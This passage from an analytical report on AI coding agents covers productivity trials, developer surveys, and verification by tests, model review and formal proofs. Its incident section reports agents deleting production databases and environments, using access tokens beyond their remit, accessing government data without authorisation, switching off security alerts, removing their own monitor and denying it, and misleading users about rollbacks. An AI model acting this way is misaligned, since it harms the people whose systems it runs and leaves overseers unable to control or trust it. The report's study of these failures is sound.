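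The effect also varies with how a project sets up its agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), complexity rose after adoption by 52.7% in projects with little agent configuration and by 26.7% in those with more structured instructions. Warnings rose by 24.1% and 14.0%, respectively. Teams that write down their rules may also review code more carefully, so adding an `AGENTS.md` file would not necessarily halve the increase in complexity. But adding one takes little effort, and a maintainer can measure the project's complexity before and after.

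## Trials and surveys with working developers

A merged pull request does not show how long a developer spent instructing the agent, reading its patch and repairing it. That time is part of the agent's cost, and an unreliable agent takes up more of it. Suppose a maintainer needs h minutes to fix a bug by hand, and c minutes to instruct an agent and check its patch. If the patch is right with probability p, and the maintainer replaces a wrong patch by starting again by hand, the average time with the agent is

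c + (1 − p) × h

The agent therefore saves time only if c is less than p × h. With h = 60 and c = 20, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time lowers the average to 32 minutes, while one that succeeds 30% of the time raises it to 62. The formula holds only if the maintainer catches every wrong patch. If a divisible-by-four patch gets through, someone will have to track down the bug later.

### METR's trial of early 2025

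*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that timed 16 open-source developers on 246 tasks. The developers had an average of five years' experience and 1,500 commits on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real issues that needed work and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor that includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers submitted their work as a pull request, made the changes that reviewers asked for, and reported their total time.

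Developers fixed the list of tasks before random assignment, which avoids a weakness of earlier field experiments. Those experiments counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, and AI can raise all three without getting more work done, for instance by making code more verbose.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%. The developers were, however, fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

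Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reading the AI's output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9% of their time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on issues they knew well, where they needed the least help. Becker and colleagues also attribute the slowdown to the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects. The trial had too few developers to measure how much each cause contributed.

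The extra time does not seem to have produced better code, since the pull requests looked similar in quality with and without AI. But the result applies to experts working in large, familiar projects with tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues thought it did not rule out large gains in new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable AI to help even experts.

### Developers who would not work without AI

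METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. With AI, their tasks took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant.

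METR regards both estimates as unreliable and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

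A trial can miss most of a speed-up if developers leave out the tasks where AI saves the most time. For example, if ten tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three, it saves 31% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Time had become harder to measure because developers would start an agent and work on something else until it finished. Based on interviews, METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

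Some of METR's proposed alternatives have the same difficulty. Assigning each participant to work either always or never with AI prevents them from holding back particular tasks, but it gives people who dislike working without AI even more reason to refuse. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had AI and eight hours to speed up the same program. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast. This design makes recruitment easier and fixes the task, but it only compares models with each other and can't measure whether either is better than working by hand.

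### More code, longer reviews

Company records cover people who would never join a trial. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 300 million work events, such as commits, tasks and meetings, from about 700 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

After a company adopted agents, its developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. However, the number of tasks it finished and deployed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether the tasks had simply become bigger, Chen and Stratton estimated how long each would take an engineer, and they found no sign of such a change.

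They trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Longer reviews could just mean that the same reviewers had more code to read. The larger share of revisions is harder to explain that way and suggests the code was less ready to merge, although reviewers may have become stricter once they knew colleagues were using agents.

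Companies were not randomly assigned to adopt agents, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. Chen and Stratton argue that when a company adopted agents depended largely on steps such as legal and security approval, which take longer in some companies for reasons unrelated to their growth. Their figures average over all employees, including those who never used the agent, so the effect on users may well be larger.

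Earlier randomised trials in companies had found gains from AI assistants. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites one with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, in which productivity rose by 26% on average. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. This pattern fits METR's first trial, whose participants were all experts in their own projects.

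These trials did not follow the code after the work was done. According to *Echoes of AI* (2025), no randomised trial before mid-2025 was designed to test whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. Most evidence on later repairs therefore still comes from repository records, where teams chose when to use an agent.

### Asking developers how much faster they are

Surveys report much larger speedups than trials do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, 87 of them software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The 18% time saving in METR's second trial is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast.

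METR also asked how much more *value* people produced, because someone can use AI to quickly do things that were hardly worth doing. For example, an agent might take minutes to build a researcher an interactive dashboard that the project didn't need. The median answers to three versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Even these lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

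Records of agents' sessions also leave the size of the speedup uncertain. In another analysis, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code made seven of its technical staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people choose to give an agent the tasks that suit it.

### Trust in output that is easy to check

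The largest recent survey is the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It received 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
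| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four answers and reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. Most of this increase may come from the change in the answers offered. The 2025 survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI output and did not include the answer "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A developer who checks every patch could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and that answer in 2026 without changing their habits or opinion. Under the older wording, trust had been falling, from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more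 than ever, but trust is slipping*.

The answer that nearly half of the respondents chose is also ambiguous, because the question does not measure how thoroughly people check patches or how often they are right when they judge one safe. For example, a developer who tests only 29 February 2024 would trust the divisible-by-four patch.

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of respondents use AI to write code in areas they know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers seem to avoid using AI for work where a mistake would reach users at once, although company rules may explain part of the difference.

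Our World in Data warns that the Stack Overflow survey is not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it. Developers who now ask an agent instead of searching the site may be missing from the results, and they may trust agents more than the average respondent.

### The rules developers write for agents

The instructions developers write for an agent also show what they expect of it. *Towards AI as a Collaborative Partner* (Shi, 2026), a Google study, collected 91 sets of these instructions, sorted the behaviour developers asked for, and checked the result in interviews with 15 experienced professional developers. It identified four broad expectations: an agent should follow the project's standards and processes, ensure that the code is good and reliable, solve problems effectively, and collaborate with the developer.

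Hidden tests mostly measure the third of these and part of the second. An agent that fixes leap-year handling but renames a public function without asking has solved the problem but worked poorly with the developer. Maintainers in METR's study similarly rejected working patches that ignored a project's conventions.

The rules record what developers want but don't measure how often agents comply. They may also be a misleading guide to what matters most, because developers have little reason to write down that a patch should fix the bug, and they may add a rule only after an agent has annoyed them.

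An earlier experiment suggests why collaboration is on the list. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave regular users of a coding assistant a more independent agent. The agent reduced their effort and helped with tasks they might not have finished otherwise, but making sure users understood what it was doing remained a problem. A developer who cannot follow how an agent reached its patch will need longer to check it. Three of the four researchers worked for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so they had an interest in agents doing well.

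### Ease, speed and quality

Developers can be slower with AI and still have good reason to like it. Some participants in METR's first trial said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. In Stack Overflow's survey, 62% viewed AI tools favourably. These answers are good evidence that people want to use the tools, but they are weaker evidence about speed, which participants in the first trial badly misjudged. A trial can measure speed on the tasks it includes, but it usually ends before late bugs appear. Repository records include those bugs, but not the time people spent preventing others.

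Studies also define productivity in very different ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 productivity measures in the research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting. Two studies may appear to conflict only because one counted pull requests and the other counted finished projects.

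A team could randomly assign its own tasks to be done with or without AI, as METR did, but it would need many tasks. METR's first trial had 246, and its confidence interval was still 37 percentage points wide. With 40 tasks and similar variation, the interval would be about 90 points wide, and the team could detect only an enormous effect. It would be more practical to record how many minutes people spend checking and repairing each patch from an agent, and whether the patch needs another fix later. Developers could keep using AI, and after a few months the team would know which kinds of task take more time to check than they save.

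## Incident reports

Most of the evidence so far concerns code that someone could review before it reached users. An agent with access to a *production* system, the live system that customers depend on, can do harm before anyone reviews its work. Public accounts of such failures come mainly from the people affected and the companies involved, who often disagree about the cause.

### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

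Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, during his 12-day experiment with the agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

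Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to Lemkin's posts by saying that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

Some records of the case are wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor with AI-generated text, describes the data loss as permanent, but the owner recovered the database. A count of permanent losses based on such entries would wrongly include this case.

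### A disruption at Amazon, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a live system. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire, which compares this account with Amazon's, adds that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

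Amazon blamed the engineers' access settings, not the AI. It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer had asked about it. Amazon nevertheless made peer review mandatory for production access. The two sides also disagreed about a second outage, which a spokesperson said had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

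The two explanations of the December disruption are compatible. The settings gave Kiro too much access, and Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment as a repair. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have caused the same damage, but a script would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that instruction.

Amazon also disputed reports that AI-written code had caused outages in its online shop in March 2026. It said only one of the outages involved AI, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Incident counts could differ depending on whether their definition of an AI incident includes such a case.

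### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for trying out changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, describes how the agent ran into a problem with login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

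Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether it could recover the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to its employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane disagree on two points:

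- *Access.* Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab says that tokens with narrower access existed, but he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.
- *Backups.* Crane wrote that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups along with the data. Abdelwahab says that they only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies for disasters.

Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so it overstates the permanent loss, but his customers did lose a working day. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API, as it already did for deletions in its dashboard. It also delays the deletion of backups.

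Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the agent wrote it afterwards, in response to an angry question, and Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether a rollback would work. The rule the PocketOS agent quoted was about destructive Git commands, so it did not literally cover a request to a cloud provider, although its purpose clearly applied.

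A planning mode might have prevented the deletion, if it worked. Crane cites a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, in which an agent deleted files and shut down running programs after the user had told it not to run anything.

### OpenAI's published cases

The three cases above arose in software engineering or in running software, but OpenAI's published cases cover a wider range of work. In July 2026 a group of its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later set up a public page for incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had often taken months to discover or disclose them.

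The first four rows of the table come from that page. OpenAI described the last two cases separately on 20 October.

| Date in 2026 | Task | What the agent did | Software engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Research | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission | No |
| June | Looking up public data | Accessed and changed live internal systems | No |
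| 26 June | A test task | Paid with a cryptocurrency wallet that it had no permission to use | Unclear |
| 6 October | Grading an evaluation | Tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings | No |
| 3 October | Repairing a testing system | Switched off security alerts | Yes |
| 6 October | Copying code from another project | Removed its monitor, then denied having done so | Yes |

OpenAI did not discover the wallet payment until September. It says it has since tightened its security controls, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring.

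The best-known case is the breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an agent on a health research task in June accessed both public and non-public data. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. He ordered a forensic investigation and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the months of delay before Australia learned of the breach. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest there were delays in Canberra too. Forlini does not name the government website in the hospital-bed case, so it is unclear whether that was the same event.

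The two monitoring cases are more relevant to coding agents because both occurred during routine internal programming jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the first agent had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It may have mistaken the alerts for messages it was supposed to prevent. The second agent's denial is harder to explain as an attempt to follow instructions. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for either case and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

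### Failures outside the benchmark container

Incident reports reveal kinds of failure that benchmark containers rarely allow, such as the misuse of a forgotten access token or the removal of a monitor. They also record what agents say after a failure. In the Replit case and the second monitoring case, the agents gave users false information when the users needed to know what had happened.

The cases also suggest that severity depends heavily on access. If the PocketOS agent had found a token that worked only in staging, the same decision would have deleted only a test database. If deletions had taken effect after a 48-hour delay, someone could have undone this one in a few minutes. An agent that can only submit pull requests to the date library may write the divisible-by-four patch, but it cannot delete a rental firm's bookings. Permission systems and sandboxes therefore matter even for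 an agent that seldom makes mistakes.

But the reports are poor evidence that one model is more dangerous than another. Opus 4.6 deleted a database at PocketOS, where it had access to a powerful token, but it is unclear whether another model would have done the same in that situation.

### The missing denominator

To estimate how often agents cause such damage, one would need to know how many runs ended without incident. The number of published cases depends on three quantities:

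published cases = runs × failure rate × share of failures published

Suppose a company publishes 19 cases. They could fit failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. If they come from 10 million runs and the company found and published every failure, the rate is about two per million. If they come from 100,000 runs and the company published only a tenth of the failures, the rate is about two per thousand.

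Companies choose much of what they disclose. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to examples it had already shared. It also acknowledged that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

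METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation. It lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 24 of them from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI post. A company that investigates and publishes more will have more cases listed, so these counts are poor evidence of how often each company's models misbehave. METR acknowledges that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or undetected. No agent in the 44 cases had effectively disabled its monitors, but METR compiled the catalogue before OpenAI's October cases.

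OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a search of more than 180,000 public transcripts that found 698 credible cases of scheming, or about 0.4%. This is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because people are probably more likely to post a transcript when something strange has happened. The number of cases grew 4.9-fold over about six months, while online discussion of scheming grew 1.7-fold, so greater public interest seems unlikely to explain all of the growth. A rapid increase in the number of agents in use may also have contributed.

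Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. That could well be true, but to show it, Amazon would have to publish how many production changes its agents and its engineers each made, and how many of each group's changes caused harm.

Some companies could calculate failure rates. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes how OpenAI uses a model to review tens of millions of interactions by its internal coding agents. Dividing the confirmed failures by the number of interactions would give a rate for OpenAI's internal use. That rate would leave out failures the monitor missed, including any that occurred after an agent removed the monitor.

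### What a report should record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers, and the companies that deploy agents, keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give investigators access to them on request. In the PocketOS case, logs would be better evidence than the agent's confession. The cases here suggest that a report should also include

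- the task, the instructions, and the versions of the model and harness;
- everything the agent could access, including any tokens within its reach;
- when the failure happened, when someone noticed it and when the company disclosed it;
- the harm, how much of it was later reversed, and corrections to earlier accounts;
- the number of similar runs, with similar access, over the same period.

The last item would supply the missing denominator for an incident rate. It should leave out runs in sealed containers, because counting them would make the rate look too low. A company may not want to publish how much it uses agents, but it could give the figure in confidence to a regulator or outside investigator.

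A scheme also needs a rule for which events to report. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki case fits neither category neatly. A threshold based on harm would also exclude near misses. If an agent repeats the PocketOS mistake and deletes another database at Railway, but someone restores it within 48 hours, such a rule might not require a report.

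## Checking each change instead of rating the agent

A team seldom knows how often its agent fails, and even 300 trials without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. The team can manage without knowing the rate if it treats every patch as possibly wrong and merges only those that pass strong checks. These checks protect the code but not the systems the agent can reach while it works, so an agent with access to a live database still needs limits on its permissions.

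The approach depends on changes being easier to check than to produce, which they often are. To repair the date library, an agent has to find the month table, work out the rule and avoid breaking anything else. Checking the repair takes only a short loop that compares the library with Python's calendar for all 9,999 years that Python's dates cover.

A check can still miss a bug if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the patch. If an agent writes both the patch and the test on the assumption that every fourth year is a leap year, the test will pass despite the bug. A check can also enforce the wrong requirement. If the maintainer's instructions define every fourth year as a leap year, a check that follows them exactly will accept the same bug.

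### Tests written by machine

*Fuzzing*, an older way to generate tests, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It needs no knowledge of the right answers, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic errors rarely trigger the failures such tools detect. For example, a date library that accepts 29 February 1900, a date that didn't exist, doesn't crash. A language model can write both the input and the expected answer, working from the issue, the documentation or the code.

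To measure how strong the resulting tests are, researchers plant faults in correct code and count how many the tests catch. Each faulty version is a *mutant*, and the share caught is the *mutation score*. Suppose the date library has the correct rule:

```
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The `%` sign gives the remainder after division. Here are three mutants and what happens as the tests cover more years:

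| Seeded fault | Tests for 2023 and 2024 | 1900 added | 1800 added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Century rule removed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 400 becomes 200 | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The mutation score rises from one in three to three in three. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system that limits each mutant to one changed line. This limit assumes that programmers usually write nearly correct code and that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. The first assumption may suit agents less well, since an agent that misreads an issue can write a long patch that solves the wrong problem. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a harder check, in which a model is given the existing tests and tries to write a fault that passes them.

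*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared an agent's own tests with tests from a separate verifier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. The same model, acting as the verifier in a fresh context, then wrote new tests, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. Over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of 46 seeded faults and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The builder had often handled a subtle case correctly without testing it, so a later change could have broken that case unnoticed.

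A verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, caught only 85.1%. This result covers one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at the job, but it is a reason not to assume that a different vendor's model will have different blind spots. Writing the tests from the specification also led the verifier, in 91% of runs, to raise at least one question that the specification left open, which a person could answer before the code was finished.

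The verifier's extra tests also rejected 14 of the builder's 15 programs, even though all 15 were correct. Six of these rejections disappeared when Sion and April corrected a fault in the software that ran the tests, but eight remained. Although only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were wrong, that is enough to cause trouble when one failure blocks a merge. If each test in a suite of 100 has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, about half of such suites contain at least one wrong test.

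The builder made no mistakes, so the experiment could not show whether the tests would catch a real bad patch. Machine-written tests did catch real bad patches in the benchmark audits, but those audits had a reference patch for comparison, which doesn't exist for a new bug. In *ExecCritic*, GPT-5.6 had no reference patch, and tests from a separate agent raised its resolve rates only modestly. Machine-written tests therefore seem worth having, though nobody should expect them to catch 95% of an agent's real errors.

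### Review by another model

A reviewing model reads a patch and comments on it, as a maintainer would. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models 350 pull requests that people had already commented on. When shown only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues people had flagged. All eight did worse when they were also given the surrounding files and related code.

Some of that gap may be disagreement, because people flag matters of taste and also miss real faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using pull requests with a known defect. The best systems still found only about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would overestimate how many defects it catches. Two of the three review systems in the study could not run code, and one that can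 might do better. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also reports that models missed many defects when a review ran over several rounds of discussion and revision.

A reviewer that objects more often would miss less but raise more false alarms. How much these matter depends on how many patches are bad. If a share q of the code is faulty, and the reviewer rejects a share d of faulty code and a share f of correct code, then the share of its rejections that hit correct code is

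f(1 − q) / (f(1 − q) + dq)

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gives the share of rejections that would hit correct code for six reviewing models on short functions. The share is 34.7% if 10% of the functions are faulty and 12.1% if 30% are. The 34.7% figure implies that the reviewers were about 17 times as likely to reject a faulty function as a correct one, but in that case correct functions outnumber faulty ones by nine to one. With a different set of labels for which functions were correct, the shares are 59.2% and 27.3%.

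As agents improve, then, a reviewer with fixed error rates will waste more of people's time for every fault it finds. Asking the reviewer only for a verdict produced fewer false alarms than also asking for an explanation and a fix, though a developer may want the explanation. A second review of the same code sometimes changed the verdict.

*CR-Bench-v2* recommends using these systems to assist human reviewers, not to decide what to merge, and the figures support this. A model's objections are worth reading, but a lack of objections is weak evidence that a patch is sound.

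### What a formal proof establishes

Tests and reviews sample a program's behaviour. A *formal proof* can cover every possible input. It needs a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what the code must do, and a chain of reasoning from the code to that statement. Here is a complete example in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

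theorem double_correct (n : Nat) : double n = 2 * n := by
  unfold double
  omega
```

The first line defines the function. The theorem's first line contains the specification that, for every natural number n, the result equals 2 × n. The last two lines are the proof, which replaces `double n` with its definition and then calls a procedure for simple arithmetic. Lean checks each step. If the function returned n + 1 instead, Lean would reject any proof of the theorem, even though a test with n = 1 would pass.

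Proof checking suits language models well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that it does not matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is also a small program that people can examine closely.

But the checker cannot verify that the specification is the right one. Someone could specify that 29 February is valid exactly when the year is divisible by four, and Lean would accept a proof that the bad patch meets that specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a subtler case. A model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal statement is trivially provable whatever value it gives for 3^(x+2).

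Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, add that a proof may apply to a model's description of the code rather than to the code itself. They cite tests in which leading models wrote descriptions that were almost always valid in form but scored only about 46% for how well they matched the real software. Verifying the compiled program directly avoids this problem.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

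Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents an October project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed generated data to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

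1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software generates the specification automatically: this program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean.
4. Rocq checks the proof. If Claude finds a real bug on the way, it repairs the library and proves the repaired version.

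The project covered 239 of these fuzz tests and exposed hundreds of bugs. What each proof guarantees has exact limits:

- *Property.* The program ends normally, without a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
- *Inputs.* The guarantee holds for every input smaller than 64 MB.
- *Use.* It covers only the calls to the library that the fuzz test makes.
- *Machine.* It applies to a single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, with all library code built in, under a formal model of the processor and of Linux.

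The easiest limit to overlook is that a proof covers only the ways the fuzz test uses the library. Lim and colleagues describe a library that opens some data, reads from it and closes it. The fuzz test reads once, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But a user who reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. In 29 of the libraries, the fuzz tests called 22.1% of the available functions on average. Lim and colleagues wrote broader test programs that reach 89.3% and allow any permitted order of calls, and have released them as challenges for others to prove.

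The Anthropic project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years, but it shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification says, which is much more than never crashing. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how agents verified xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days, which is a closer comparison with seL4.

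Proofs do seem to be reliable for what they cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude attack a compression program that agents had written and verified in Lean. After 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every such proof assumes is correct, and a way to crash the program's archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything.

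People therefore have less to read, but what remains matters more. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that a person has to trust. That much preparation would make little sense for a routine patch to the date library, where a loop over 9,999 years is enough to check the change. It is more worthwhile for code that many programs share, where an agent can redo the proof after each patch while the specification stays the same.

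### Two checks in a row

Since every check misses something, a team will want more than one. Suppose that 20% of an agent's changes are bad and that each of two checks catches 80% of the bad ones. If the checks are independent, the share of all changes that are bad and still slip through is

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If the second check misses exactly the faults that the first one misses, it adds nothing, and the share of all changes that are bad and pass both checks is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. Real pairs of checks probably fall between this case and independent misses. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the share would be 2.4%.

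Checks that fail independently are hard to obtain. Sion and April cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed programs still failed in correlated ways. The divisible-by-four patch could pass three quite different checks: tests that leave out 1900, a review by a model that misses that case, and a proof that the library never crashes.

The assumption that each check catches 80% of defects is also generous for model review. If the second check is a reviewer that finds a third of defects, 2.7% of changes slip through even if its misses are independent. False alarms also add up. If each check wrongly stops 10% of good changes, independently of the other, the pair stops 19% of them, and 44% of the changes that someone must then look into would be fine.

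A team can measure the overlap by running both checks on 100 bad patches from its own past. If each check misses 20, independent checks would miss about four of the same patches. If they miss 15 of the same patches, about 3% of all changes will be bad and pass both checks, and the team should find out what those 15 have in common before it adds another check of the same kind.
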